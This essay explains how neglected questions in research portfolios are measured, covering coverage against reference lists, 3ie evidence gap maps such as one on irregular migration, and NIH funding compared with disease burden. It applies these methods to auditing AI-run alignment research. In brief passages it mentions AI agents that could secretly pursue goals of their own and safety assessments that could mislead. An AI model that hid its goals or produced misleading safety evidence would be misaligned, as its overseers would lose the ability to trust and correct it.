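# Measuring which questions a research portfolio neglects, and whether the methods could audit AI-produced alignment research

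## What counts as a neglected question

A research portfolio is all the studies that a funder, field, laboratory or group of AI agents has produced or is paying for. The grants of a cancer charity form a portfolio, and so do all the published trials of malaria treatments. Judging a portfolio involves asking whether its studies are sound and whether together they address the questions that matter. Peer review, replication and re-analysis help check soundness, and most researchers know them well. The methods for finding what a portfolio leaves out are less familiar, and come from medicine, development economics, funding agencies and the branch of social science that studies science.

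A neglected question can be one that has no studies, one that has fewer studies than its importance warrants, or one that nobody has thought of. A method that works well for one kind can be useless for another, so a small invented example will help define the terms.

### Sound studies and missing questions

Suppose a health agency lists ten questions about a chronic lung disease. They include whether the standard drug shortens attacks in adults, whether it prevents attacks, whether it is safe for children, how doctors could detect the disease early, whether damp housing causes it, and why patients stop taking their medicine. Over several years the agency pays for 100 studies. Reviewers re-run the statistics in all 100, compare the conclusions with the data and find no mistakes, so the portfolio scores 100 out of 100.

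All 100 studies, however, concern the three questions about the drug. The other seven questions have none.

The reviewers could not have discovered this by working harder, because they judge one study at a time and a question without studies gives them nothing to read. If a second agency with the same list paid for ten correct studies on each of the ten questions, it would also score 100 out of 100. Any score that averages verdicts on single studies would therefore be the same for both portfolios. Better reviewers would catch more errors, and a larger sample would give a firmer estimate of the error rate, but neither would reveal anything about damp housing. To see the difference between the two agencies, someone has to sort the studies by question and compare the result with the list.

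An agency could also fail in the opposite way, by paying for one badly designed study on each of the ten questions. The usual measure, coverage, therefore counts only adequate studies. It is the share of important questions that a portfolio addresses with such studies. If ten or more correct studies are enough to answer any question on the list, the first agency's coverage is 30% (3 out of 10) and the second's is 100%.

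### The list and what it leaves out

The calculation depends on the agency's ten questions. These are its reference list, meaning the list of questions, needs or objects against which someone compares a portfolio. Gaps can't be counted without such a list. A listed gap is a question on the reference list with few or no studies, and the lung disease portfolio has at least seven.

Suppose that the standard drug slowly damages the memory of people who take it for thirty years. This matters a great deal to patients, but the agency never put it on the reference list. A question that matters but is not on the list is an unlisted gap. However carefully the agency sorts its studies, it will not find this gap, because the list has no line for memory.

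A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let M be the set of questions that really matter, L the reference list, and S the set of questions with adequate studies. Coverage is then

|M ∩ S| / |M|

where the bars mean "the number of questions in". But nobody has M written down. What an auditor can actually calculate is

|L ∩ S| / |L|

and the two agree for certain only when the list contains exactly the questions that matter. If the agency overlooked five important questions and has no studies of them, its true coverage is 3 out of 15, or 20%, while its own calculation still gives 30%. If it overlooked twenty, the true figure is 10%.

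Measured coverage can also be too low. Suppose that four of the seven unstudied questions were on the list out of habit and have no bearing on anyone's health, and that the agency overlooked nothing. Then only six questions matter, the studies deal with three of them, and true coverage is 50%. True coverage could therefore be much higher or much lower than a measured 30%, and we can't tell which from the measurement alone.

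The studies can sometimes show that the list is incomplete. If four of the agency's 100 studies had fitted none of the ten questions, that would have been good evidence that the list was too short, and the agency could have added the questions those four studies addressed. This method finds only questions that somebody has already studied, so it would miss the effect on memory, which is neither on the list nor covered by any of the studies.

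### Three findings under one name

A "research gap" can mean that no studies exist, that too few exist to meet the need, or that nobody has posed the question. Each kind of gap takes different evidence to establish and a different remedy to fill.

Showing that no studies exist requires a question and a thorough search. The search is the weak point, because relevant studies may be in a language the searchers don't read, in an unpublished company file, or under a different technical name. A claim that nobody has studied damp housing therefore means only that a particular search, using certain databases and search terms, found nothing. If the search was good and the question is worth studying, the remedy is to fund a study.

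Judging whether a question has too few studies relative to need also requires a measure of need. For the lung disease, need might be the share of the disease's total harm that bears on each question. The numbers below are invented, like the rest of the example. The last column is the research-to-need ratio, a topic's share of research divided by its share of need. A ratio below 1 means the topic is under-studied.

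| Listed question | Studies | Share of research | Share of need | Research-to-need ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the drug shorten attacks in adults? | 60 | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Does the drug prevent attacks? | 30 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Is the drug safe for children? | 10 | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| The other seven questions together | 0 | 0% | 40% | 0 |

Safety for children has ten studies, so a simple count of questions with no studies would not flag it as neglected. Yet it accounts for 40% of the need and receives 10% of the research. Another study there may well be worth more than the first study of a question that affects very few people. A funder who looks for questions with no studies may therefore choose different priorities from one who looks for questions with too few studies relative to need.

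The table also shows how much measured coverage depends on the auditor's rules for counting. If ten studies are not enough to settle whether a drug is safe for children, the agency has adequately studied only two of its ten questions, and coverage falls from 30% to 20%. If the auditor keeps the looser standard but weights each question by its share of need, coverage rises to 60%, because the three studied questions carry that much of the weight. All three figures are calculated correctly from the same portfolio. Readers therefore learn very little from a coverage figure unless the auditor also states the rule behind it.

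A question that nobody has posed does not show up as an empty line, a failed search or a low ratio. Questions can be missing from a list for two reasons. Sometimes somebody has thought of the question but the people who wrote the list have not. For example, patients may have complained about their memory for years on a website that no official reads. Asking more people, or different kinds of people, can fix that. In other cases the question has occurred to no one, perhaps because nobody has yet taken the drug for thirty years. A longer consultation will not help then, and finding the question requires something other than collecting the opinions people already hold.

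The confusion does the most damage when people mistake a blank space in a chart of research for the discovery of a question nobody had thought of. Whoever made the chart had to think of the question before they could include a space for it.

### Where the lists come from

Every method for finding neglected questions uses a reference list or a substitute for one. The most useful way to compare the methods is by where that list comes from and who or what could have left something off it.

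A systematic review finds, judges and combines all studies of one question by a method fixed in advance, so its list of questions has a single entry. An evidence gap map places existing studies in a grid, usually of interventions against outcomes, so that gaps appear as empty cells. Its makers choose the rows and columns. A medical funder can take its list from statistics on illness and death, and compare each disease's share of the budget with its share of the harm. Biologists who study neglected human genes have an unusual advantage because the genome gives them a list that nobody had to invent. They can count precisely how many genes have attracted little research.

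Most subjects have no such catalogue. A statistician can instead collect several independently written lists and use their overlap to estimate how many questions appear on none of them, but this doesn't identify the missing questions. Other researchers search the literature directly, for instance by computing which subjects are closely related and which combinations of subjects no study has tried. This approach misses any subject that no author has written about.

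### Why the matter arises for AI research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little help) do much or all of the work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe one version of developers' plan for this. People first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests of other models, and they confirm that these agents are not secretly pursuing goals of their own. The agents then help produce the safety evidence for the next generation, which takes over more of the research, and so on. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take on the main responsibility for the research.

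The paper, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this could yield dangerously misleading safety assessments even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In a footnote to that argument, Bowkis and colleagues mention the task of steering a body of research, which includes judging whether "the research corpus is sufficiently broad". They count it among the tasks that are hard to supervise, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. In the example above, this task is noticing damp housing, and then noticing memory.

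They expect people to keep doing such work at first. Early on, humans would set research directions and judge how representative the experiments are. Later, agents would propose the directions, and humans would act more like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. The comparison is useful because funding bodies have spent years trying to find out what their grants leave out, and their successes and failures are on record. The AI case is harder in one respect. Bowkis and colleagues expect the number of properties that researchers must test to grow as models become more capable and gain more ways to misbehave. A reference list for alignment would then go out of date even if it had been complete when written, and coverage could fall even if every existing study remained correct.

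It is hard to measure from outside how much AI research has been handed over to AI systems. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic produced this figure about itself, using its own models to make the ratings. "Leads" still implies human supervision, and the figure covers AI research in general, with no separate value for alignment.

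A partial outside check came in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the findings, METR heard that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance and much less through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. Outside readers have little evidence to go on, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. So for now, 26% is best read as a rough sign of direction.

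METR's work also illustrates the problem with lists on a small scale. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that the index behind one such estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify, and so may exaggerate the real gain. Research by AI agents also tends to start from easily verified tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents worked on ten alignment failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. These failures were, in effect, a reference list that people had settled before the agents began. The researchers checked for damage to the models' other abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and they acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not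 measure. They also caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

If agents can produce sound studies of listed questions cheaply and in large numbers, a laboratory could come to resemble the first health agency, with far more than 100 correct studies and no idea what they leave out. Whether existing methods could reveal these omissions depends on whether they can find gaps that nobody had already imagined. A fair test is whether a method has ever found a question that was missing from its starting list, without relying on someone who already had that question in mind.

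## Evidence gap maps and systematic reviews

An evidence gap map is a grid, usually with kinds of programme down the side and the results people care about across the top. These rows and columns define the set of questions against which gaps are measured. The format suits research on what works, such as whether cash payments keep children in school.

Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, trace the earliest maps of research to 2003, when groups at Yale and at the EPPI-Centre, a British unit that specialises in reviewing research, each published one. The name "evidence gap map" and its grid format came from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), a non-profit organisation that funds and collects evaluations of development programmes. Its first map, in 2010, covered the effects of farming programmes on health and nutrition. Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues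 (2013) described the method in *Evidence Gap Maps*, and other organisations soon made their own versions. Saran and White cite a count of 73 maps in international development, with half of the completed ones commissioned in 2016.

### Making a map

The makers begin by choosing a sector, such as HIV or farming, and defining the map's rows and columns. Snilstveit and colleagues want the rows to include every important intervention in the sector and the columns to include every outcome that matters to policy. They order the outcomes as a programme would produce them, from intermediate results such as knowledge to final results such as infections, and then cost-effectiveness. To find these interventions and outcomes, the makers read policy documents, earlier frameworks and existing studies, and consult academics, officials, practitioners and funders. For a map on climate change, 3ie drafted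 a framework from the literature and one-to-one conversations, then revised it in response to comments from a workshop of funders and policymakers.

Most 3ie maps include only impact evaluations, which compare people who received a programme with similar people who did not, and systematic reviews of those evaluations. These maps would exclude even a careful, useful survey of why patients stop taking their medicine.

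The search has to cover every row at once, so it can't be as thorough for each row as a search on a single question. Snilstveit and colleagues list some permissible shortcuts, including searching only in English, searching a limited period, and starting from specialist collections and following their citations. They cite a test by the Global Evidence Mapping Initiative, an Australian project on brain and spinal injuries, in which a simple search returned far fewer references than a highly sensitive one but missed no important ones. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison in one branch of medicine.

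Screeners then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, to decide which studies to include. Ideally two people do this independently, although Snilstveit and colleagues acknowledge that 3ie did not do so consistently in its early maps. A coder assigns each included study to the rows and columns it covers. One study of two programmes and three outcomes can appear in six cells, so a map has more entries than studies.

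Coding involves judgement, and Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025) warn in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* that it can introduce subjective bias. They also report that more than 70% of the mapping reviews they examined in earlier work had no protocol, a plan written before the search. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers chose the categories before seeing the studies or shaped them afterwards to fit.

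3ie staff next rate each systematic review as high, medium or low confidence with a standard checklist, but they do not rate the impact evaluations. Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues (2017), in *3ie evidence gap maps*, explain that rating one evaluation would take a statistically trained person two to four hours. A map with 500 evaluations would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours of rating, while Saran and White put the usual time for making a whole map at three to six months. Leaving the evaluations unrated makes coverage harder to measure, since a cell with ten evaluations may not contain a single adequate one.

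The map goes online as a grid of bubbles, with larger bubbles for more studies. Grey bubbles stand for impact evaluations. Green, orange and red stand for reviews of high, medium and low confidence, and blue for reviews still in progress. Users can filter by country or study design and follow links to summaries. Most maps show what evidence exists but not what it found. According to Saran and White, people who commission maps often misunderstand this.

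### Missing studies and missing syntheses

Snilstveit and colleagues distinguish absolute gaps, where few or no impact evaluations exist, from synthesis gaps, where many evaluations exist but no recent, good-quality review combines them. Filling a synthesis gap means reviewing existing studies, which usually costs much less than new fieldwork. 3ie also counts a cell as a synthesis gap if its review is more than four years old or if new studies have appeared since the review.

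When a map admits only reviews, readers can easily confuse a lack of reviews with a lack of studies. 3ie's 2011 HIV map included 43 completed reviews and 11 protocols for planned ones, spread over 16 kinds of intervention and 13 kinds of outcome. It reported a lack of review evidence on voluntary male circumcision programmes in real-world settings, but this doesn't show how many trials or evaluations of circumcision researchers had carried out. The map also had the reverse problem. Two of its reviews, on care programmes such as family support and help for affected children, had found no study that met their criteria, so a reader who saw them on the grid might have wrongly thought those questions were well studied.

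### A worked example: irregular migration

Berretta, Anda León and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing root causes and drivers of irregular migration*, mapped research on programmes that might reduce irregular migration, meaning movement across borders outside the law. The International Organization for Migration's office in Guatemala funded the map with money from the US aid agency. For the rows, the team grouped 24 kinds of intervention into four categories. Three address root causes, namely lack of economic opportunity, weak resilience to shocks such as drought, and violence. The fourth covers legal routes and information about the risks. The 19 columns include various kinds of migration, the intention to migrate, and knowledge of the risks and of legal alternatives.

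Between December 2022 and April 2023, the team collected 82,125 records and had 63,484 after removing duplicates. They excluded 45,193 of these because a machine-learning classifier that 3ie had built from its earlier screening decisions gave them a 12% chance or less of being relevant. People read the titles and summaries of the remaining 18,000 or so, then 3,460 full reports, and included 89 impact evaluations and 7 systematic reviews. These studies were spread very unevenly across the four groups.

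| Group of interventions | Rows | Rows with no studies | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunities and decent work | 5 | 1 | 64 |
| Resilience against shocks | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Safe communities and violence prevention | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Safe and orderly migration | 2 | 0 | 28 |

The last column adds up to more than 96 because some studies belong to more than one group. Most of the research covers cash transfers and similar support (41 studies), information campaigns (21), and job training and other labour market programmes (16).

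These totals give a minimum for the number of empty cells. The grid has 24 × 19 = 456 cells, and the 14 rows without studies account for 266 of them. No study measured forced displacement, which has two columns, so another 20 cells are empty in the other ten rows. At least 286 cells, or 63%, are therefore empty.

The evidence in the filled cells is weaker than it looks. In 65 of the studies, migration was not the main focus, and only eight measured irregular migration. Most of the others recorded that someone had moved but not whether the move was legal. All seven reviews received the lowest confidence rating, and none reported checking its studies for bias.

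Berretta and colleagues recommended new evaluations in the empty rows, especially on violence, which policymakers treat as a main cause of migration. They asked researchers to record whether migration was internal or international and whether it was legal. They also asked funders to commission proper reviews of the well-studied rows, such as information campaigns.

### Why a studied question can stay open

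A systematic review takes up one of the crowded cells and asks what its studies found. One such review, which 3ie describes in *Synthesizing evidence to address root causes and drivers of irregular migration*, dealt with vocational training and apprenticeships. It pooled ten randomised trials in a random-effects meta-analysis, a weighted average that allows for the possibility that a programme works better in some places than others. If trial *i* estimates an effect yᵢ with variance vᵢ, the pooled estimate is

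Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects from one trial to another. Precise trials count for more. When τ² is large the weights become more equal, because a big trial in one country then reveals less about the next.

A systematic review may end without an answer, and what to do next depends on the reason. In *Development of a Framework to Identify Research Gaps from Systematic Reviews*, Robinson, Saldanha and McKoy (2011) ask reviewers to identify which of four reasons applies: too little or imprecise information, biased information, inconsistent results, or information of the wrong kind. Reviewers also describe the gap by population, intervention, comparison, outcome and setting.

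The invented lung drug shows how much the four differ. The agency had ten studies on whether the drug is safe for children. Suppose each enrolled 50 children, and the drug causes a serious reaction in one child in 1,000. The chance that none of the 500 children has the reaction is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the studies would probably miss it. That is too little information, and the remedy is a much larger study. If instead the researchers had enrolled only children who already tolerated the drug, the results would be biased, and more studies of the same design would have the same bias. If half the studies found slower growth and half did not, researchers would need to find out how the studies differed. And if every study stopped after six weeks when parents want to know about growth over five years, the researchers would have measured the wrong thing.

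Pooling the results helps reveal some of these problems. A wide margin of error around the pooled estimate suggests too little information, and a large τ² suggests inconsistency. Pooling doesn't reveal bias, because ten trials with the same flaw can agree closely on a wrong answer. Reviewers have to check each study's methods for it, which is why 3ie marks down reviews that don't.

Reviewers usually record what is still unknown in a closing section on implications for research. A useful entry names the people to study, the treatment to test, what to compare it with and what to measure. Clarke, Clarke and Clarke (2007), in *How Useful Are Cochrane Reviews in Identifying Research Needs?*, read this section in more than 2,500 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. About four in five reviews named a treatment to test, about half named outcomes, and fewer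 than a third specified the patients. Only about one in six gave all three. Hardly any concluded that no further research was needed, so the section is a poor guide to priorities even when it is specific.

In one case from anaesthesia, a review's advice on what to study next had little effect on later trials. The drug propofol often hurts when doctors inject it. A review in 2000 identified the most effective way to prevent the pain and recommended what researchers should study next, including prevention in children. *Ability of a Meta-analysis to Prevent Redundant Research* (Habre, Tramèr and colleagues, 2014) found 136 further trials on the same problem. Only a little over a third either compared a new method with the best existing one or included children. Most of the new trials cited the review, so ignorance of it can't explain the result. One topic can't establish a general rate, and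 pain on injection is unusually easy to study in a small trial.

### What an empty cell can mean

Reviewers can examine the existing studies to explain why a question is still open, but an empty cell in an evidence gap map has no studies, so the explanation has to come from elsewhere.

Some empty cells are nonsensical combinations, which arise because the grid pairs every intervention with every outcome. The migration map has a row for local crime-prevention schemes such as neighbourhood watches, and a column for the total number of migrants living in a country. No evaluation could detect the effect of a neighbourhood watch on a national total. Berretta and colleagues say that not every empty cell is a meaningful gap. For example, they would expect information campaigns, but not programmes in the other three groups, to change knowledge and attitudes about irregular migration. Three columns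 of that kind, crossed with the 22 rows outside the migration group, make 66 cells, or about one in seven of the grid. Reporting "63% of cells empty" as a measure of neglect would count these too.

Other cells make sense but don't deserve a study, perhaps because nobody is running the programme or planning to, or because neighbouring cells already make the answer clear. A grid gives every cell the same area, so trivial gaps look the same as urgent ones.

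A blank may also result from the rules for admitting studies. The seven violence-prevention rows, for example, may be blank because evaluations of violence prevention didn't ask about migration, rather than because no evaluations exist. Of the 3,460 reports the team read in full, they excluded 1,294 because the text contained no migration terms and another 1,012 because the outcomes were irrelevant. These exclusions make up two-thirds of the reports and would have included any evaluations of violence prevention that never asked about migration. Adding a migration question to surveys that are already planned might fill the gap, and would cost far less than a new trial. In its later update, 3ie makes this suggestion for development studies generally.

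Snilstveit and colleagues describe a map of youth skills programmes in which learner-centred teaching had no evaluations in low- and middle-income countries. The gap appeared only when they filtered the map by region. Its importance depends on how well findings from richer countries apply there, which the map does not show.

Finally, the search may have missed studies that exist. The migration team used English search terms and could not obtain 169 reports. The biggest risk is in the 45,193 records that the classifier removed. About 6,000 of these scored between 10% and 12%, just below the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely. The team checked a tenth of them by hand and confirmed the exclusions. Even so, if just one in 1,000 of all the removed records were eligible, the map would lack 45 studies, half as many as it contains. Statisticians can estimate such losses from the overlap between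 independent searches, but the team did not do this when checking the classifier.

The counts also depend on how studies are coded. 3ie's brief on the map, also called *Addressing root causes and drivers of irregular migration* (2023), gives 43 studies for cash transfers and similar support, where the full report gives 41. When 3ie updated the map, it reported 105 evaluations, 29 of them new, so only 76 of the original 89 remained. Such differences hardly matter in a row with many studies, but they could turn a cell with one study into an empty one.

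A gap shows neglect only if none of these explanations fits, and establishing that takes information from outside the grid. The most useful information is whether people are running the programme. 3ie's *The effects of food systems interventions on food security and nutrition outcomes* (2021) summarises a map of more than 2,000 studies, in which several widely used interventions had attracted little research. For those interventions, a row with few studies means that governments and charities are spending money on something whose effects they don't know. Snilstveit and colleagues suggested in 2013 that agencies lay a map of their current and planned projects over the map of evidence. This would show which gaps matter to the agency and which it could fill soon, because there would be a programme to evaluate.

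### Whether maps change what funders pay for

Most of the evidence that maps influence funding comes from 3ie itself. In their 2017 paper, Snilstveit and colleagues report that a map of agricultural risk had revealed few studies of how to get farmers to take up insurance, and that 3ie then funded 14 such studies with British aid money. They say that maps also helped to direct 3ie's research grants on immunisation, humanitarian aid and sanitation. They add that a map on adolescent sexual and reproductive health, paid for by the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, was helping to raise money for new evaluations.

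The insurance case is the most convincing, because it links a specific gap to a specific number of grants. But 3ie drew the map, awarded the grants and wrote the account, and nobody compared its choices with what it would have funded without the map. In some cases, the funder chose the subject before the map was made. Snilstveit and colleagues wrote in 2013 that 3ie made its agriculture map to inform a funding programme it was already planning. Such a map can affect which agricultural projects get funded, but it didn't affect the choice of agriculture over, say, policing.

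The migration map allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Its update covers April 2023 to August 2025 and adds 29 evaluations and one review. The original authors had asked above all for more evidence on irregular migration, which eight studies in their map measured. The updated map also has eight. 3ie still lists community safety and resilience among the biggest gaps. Field evaluations take years, so 28 months may be too short to judge the map's effect fairly.

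Progress was greater on the synthesis gaps. In 2026 3ie published evidence summaries on information campaigns, legal migration routes, external migration management and cash-type support, with backing from the Dutch foreign ministry. Summarising existing studies is quicker than running a trial, and 3ie could fill the gaps it had found without persuading anyone else to do fieldwork.

### Who chooses the rows

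Berretta and colleagues say they limited the root causes in their rows "out of practicality" and could have examined many more interventions, such as those against corruption or in support of human rights. Because these interventions have no rows, a lack of research on them does not appear as empty cells. Existing grids of AI safety work have the same limit.

The 2025 edition adds a group for external migration management, which includes deals with other countries and measures to deter people from setting out. None of the first map's 286 or more empty cells could have pointed to this subject. It was added because a new client was interested in it. According to 3ie (2025), the scope was meant to match the evaluation needs of the Dutch ministry's evaluation department, which was paying for the update. More broadly, 3ie's *A map of evidence maps relating to sustainable development* reports that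 a few donors and organisations largely drive which maps get funded and published.

Alvesson and Sandberg (2011), in *Generating Research Questions Through Problematization*, make a more general criticism of gap-filling. Management scholars usually justify a new study by pointing to a gap in the literature. Alvesson and Sandberg argue that such a study tends to adopt the assumptions of the studies around it, so a field can fill gaps for decades without examining those assumptions. They want researchers to identify the assumptions behind a body of work, decide which are worth challenging, and build questions on an alternative.

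The migration map is some evidence for this. 3ie describes its research question in terms of interventions "aimed at reducing irregular migration", so a fall in departures looks like success. Yet one study on the map examines whether an old-age pension helps young men from rural areas look for better work elsewhere, and there a rise in migration could be good for the family. Adding rows and columns would not raise the question of whether leaving is a harm or a benefit. Berretta and colleagues were aware of the question, and recommend measuring how programmes affect people's capacity to achieve their migration aspirations. But they got this from the theory of migration they had read, and could not have got it from the pattern of empty cells.

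Map makers consult the people who will use the map when choosing its rows, as 3ie did with its climate workshop. A wide enough consultation could bring in questions that researchers overlook, for example by reaching the lung patients who complain about their memory. But the participants in the climate workshop were funders and policymakers, who are more likely to know what agencies want to fund than what patients or farmers have noticed.

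Revising a map's categories during coding never adds an empty row, because any row added to fit a study already contains that study. The revision only makes the map look fuller. Saran and White observe that map makers usually go back and forth between the studies they find and the final list of categories. The migration map, for example, has "unspecified" columns because so many studies did not distinguish between kinds of migration.

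A better defence is that the grid can show its makers questions they had never considered, provided that both the intervention and the outcome were on their lists. They listed 24 interventions and 19 outcomes, which gave 456 combinations, and it's unlikely that anyone had thought about each one separately beforehand. Most of the surprises will be like the neighbourhood-watch example, and someone still has to pick out the few that matter.

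A map of research on land use, forestry and farming came closest to revealing a neglected question that had no cell of its own. Snilstveit and colleagues report that evaluations in this sector typically measured either environmental results or human welfare, and seldom both. Each column could look well supplied on its own, but a government could not learn from the studies whether protecting a forest makes the people who live near it poorer. The makers saw this gap only when they compared how the studies were distributed across the columns. Policymakers were already worried about the trade-off, so the question was not new to everyone.

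## Comparing a funder's spending with need

An evidence gap map doesn't show which gaps matter most, so a funder who wants to rank them has to estimate the need behind each one. This is easiest in health research, because epidemiologists already estimate how much harm each disease does. Auditors can sort a funder's grants by disease, total the money and compare each total with the harm from that disease. They have often done this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

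### Sorting the grants

The totals depend heavily on how the grants are sorted. Until 2004, British funders could each state what they spent on cancer research, but their definitions, methods and time periods differed too much to give a clear overall picture, according to *Health research* by UKRI, the UK's national research funding agency. The Health Research Classification System, introduced in 2004, gives every award one code for the area of health and another for the kind of research. Coders can split an award, so a project on eye damage caused by diabetes might count half towards eye disease and half towards metabolic disease. UKRI's *Largest study of UK health research funding released today* reports that the 2022 round covered more than 23,500 projects, 173 funders and just over £5 billion. Only £2.8 billion of that went directly to research projects, and most of the rest paid for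 infrastructure and other indirect support.

NIH uses text-mining software to match projects to categories, each defined by a list of terms that its experts choose. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) gives totals for 332 categories. One project can count towards several categories, so the totals add up to more than the money spent. NIH also points out that it does not expressly budget by category. The total for asthma, for example, is the sum of many separate decisions, and NIH may never have made a decision about asthma as a whole.

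A funder's total for a topic can change while the research stays the same. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes how NIH's reviews of its awards in 2025 changed what the government counts as minority health research, although the grants kept their funding. Anyone who compared the totals before and after could mistake the change of definition for a cut. Totals can also rise because researchers relabel their work when a topic becomes fashionable. According to *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024), some researchers added references to Alzheimer's disease to barely related grants after the US government sharply increased funding for the disease in 2016.

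The standard source on spending for diseases that mainly affect poor countries is G-FINDER, an annual survey that asks funders around the world what they spend on developing new drugs, vaccines and other products. An advisory committee helps identify whom to survey, according to notes published with the figures by the statistics website Our World in Data. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports funding of $4.17 billion for 2023, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. But a past peak is a poor measure of need, and Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024), an earlier report on the survey, says that "we still lack a good measure" of how much funding would be enough.

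Campaigners often use a political target instead. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) compares the $806 million spent on tuberculosis research in 2023 with the $5 billion a year that countries agreed to at a United Nations meeting. Spending was about 16% of the target. The target came out of a negotiation, and TB Alliance, which develops tuberculosis drugs, would benefit from more money.

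### The research-to-need ratio

Most studies of health funding measure need in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Epidemiologists multiply the years people live with an illness by a weight for its severity, then add the years people lose by dying early. Someone who lives for 20 years with a disease weighted at 0.2, and then dies 10 years early, loses 20 × 0.2 + 10 = 14 DALYs. The US National Academies' report *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) describes comparing total DALYs with NIH funding as the dominant approach.

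For disease *i*, with spending xᵢ and burden bᵢ, the research-to-need ratio is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ / X) / (bᵢ / B)

where X is all the funder's spending and B is the burden of all diseases together. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, published figures for 46 diseases from which anyone can calculate it. In 2019 NIH spent $112 million of its $39,420 million on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing progressively harder. That is 0.28%. COPD caused 5.02 million of the 111.07 million DALYs lost in the United States, or 4.52%. The ratio is 0.28 / 4.52, or about 0.06. To bring it up to 1, NIH would have had to spend roughly $1.8 billion, 16 times as much.

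| Disease, 2019 | NIH spending ($ million) | Share of NIH spending | Share of US DALYs | Research-to-need ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 3,037 | 7.7% | 0.37% | 21 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 2,398 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| Drug use disorders | 1,621 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 0.75 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1,443 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 0.45 |
| COPD | 112 | 0.28% | 4.5% | 0.06 |

The ratio for dementia rose from 0.8 in 2008 to 3.3 in 2019, almost entirely because of increased funding, since dementia's share of the burden hardly changed. Over the same period, NIH cut its HIV spending by 19% after inflation, but the ratio for HIV rose from 16 to 21 because the burden fell even faster. If research helped to reduce that burden, its success made HIV look more overfunded, because the ratio counts the harm a disease does with current treatments and leaves out the harm those treatments prevent.

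A ratio of 1 has little special meaning either. About 40% of NIH's money goes to other diseases, administration and work that belongs to no single disease. If an auditor leaves that money out and counts only the burden of the 46 diseases, every ratio in the table rises by 13%. The ratio for injuries, which are not in the table, would rise from 0.86 to 0.97. COPD would still be below 1, but the change could affect whether a disease with a ratio near 1 looks underfunded.

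### How much of the spending burden explains

To judge the whole portfolio at once, researchers measure how well a disease's burden predicts its funding. They plot each disease's funding against its burden, fit a line through the points, and calculate R², the proportion of the variation in funding that the line accounts for. An R² of 100% means every disease lies on the line, and 0% means burden doesn't help predict funding.

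*The relation between funding by the National Institutes of Health and the burden of disease* (Gross, Anderson and Powe, 1999) compared NIH funding for 29 conditions in 1996 with several measures of their burden in 1994. Funding was unrelated to the number of people who had a disease or newly fell ill with it, and only weakly related to deaths and years of life lost. Disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) predicted funding best, explaining 39% of the variation. Some diseases looked well funded or poorly funded depending on the measure, but AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia looked generously funded on every one.

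By then Congress had asked for a review of how NIH set its priorities, and the Institute of Medicine had recommended in 1998 that NIH pay more attention to disease burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the analysis for the same number of conditions, using NIH funding from 2006 and burden from 2004. DALYs now explained 33% of the variation in funding. AIDS received $2,474 million more than the line predicted, while depression received $719 million less, injuries $691 million less and COPD $613 million less. Using worldwide burden or forecasts of future burden did not improve the match. Adding the income of charities devoted to each disease raised the explained share to 41%. This is consistent with the suspicion that lobbying affects funding, although charities may also grow up around diseases that scientists already study.

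A fitted line predicts only what NIH typically spends on a disease with a given burden. In the data from Gillum and colleagues, doubling the DALYs went with only 37% more money, so diseases with a large burden could receive the predicted amount and still have ratios well below 1. Whether a disease appears underfunded can also depend on the model. Conditions around birth received $297 million more than the main model predicted, but $194 million less than predicted by a model that required zero funding at zero burden.

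Ballreich and colleagues also found that past funding predicts a disease's current funding much better than burden does. Across their 46 diseases, funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in 2019 funding, while DALYs explained 29%. After they controlled for past funding, burden was not a statistically significant predictor. The correlation between changes in burden and changes in funding was only 0.08. Ballreich and colleagues suggest that researchers and NIH staff who have spent their careers on a disease may argue for keeping its budget.

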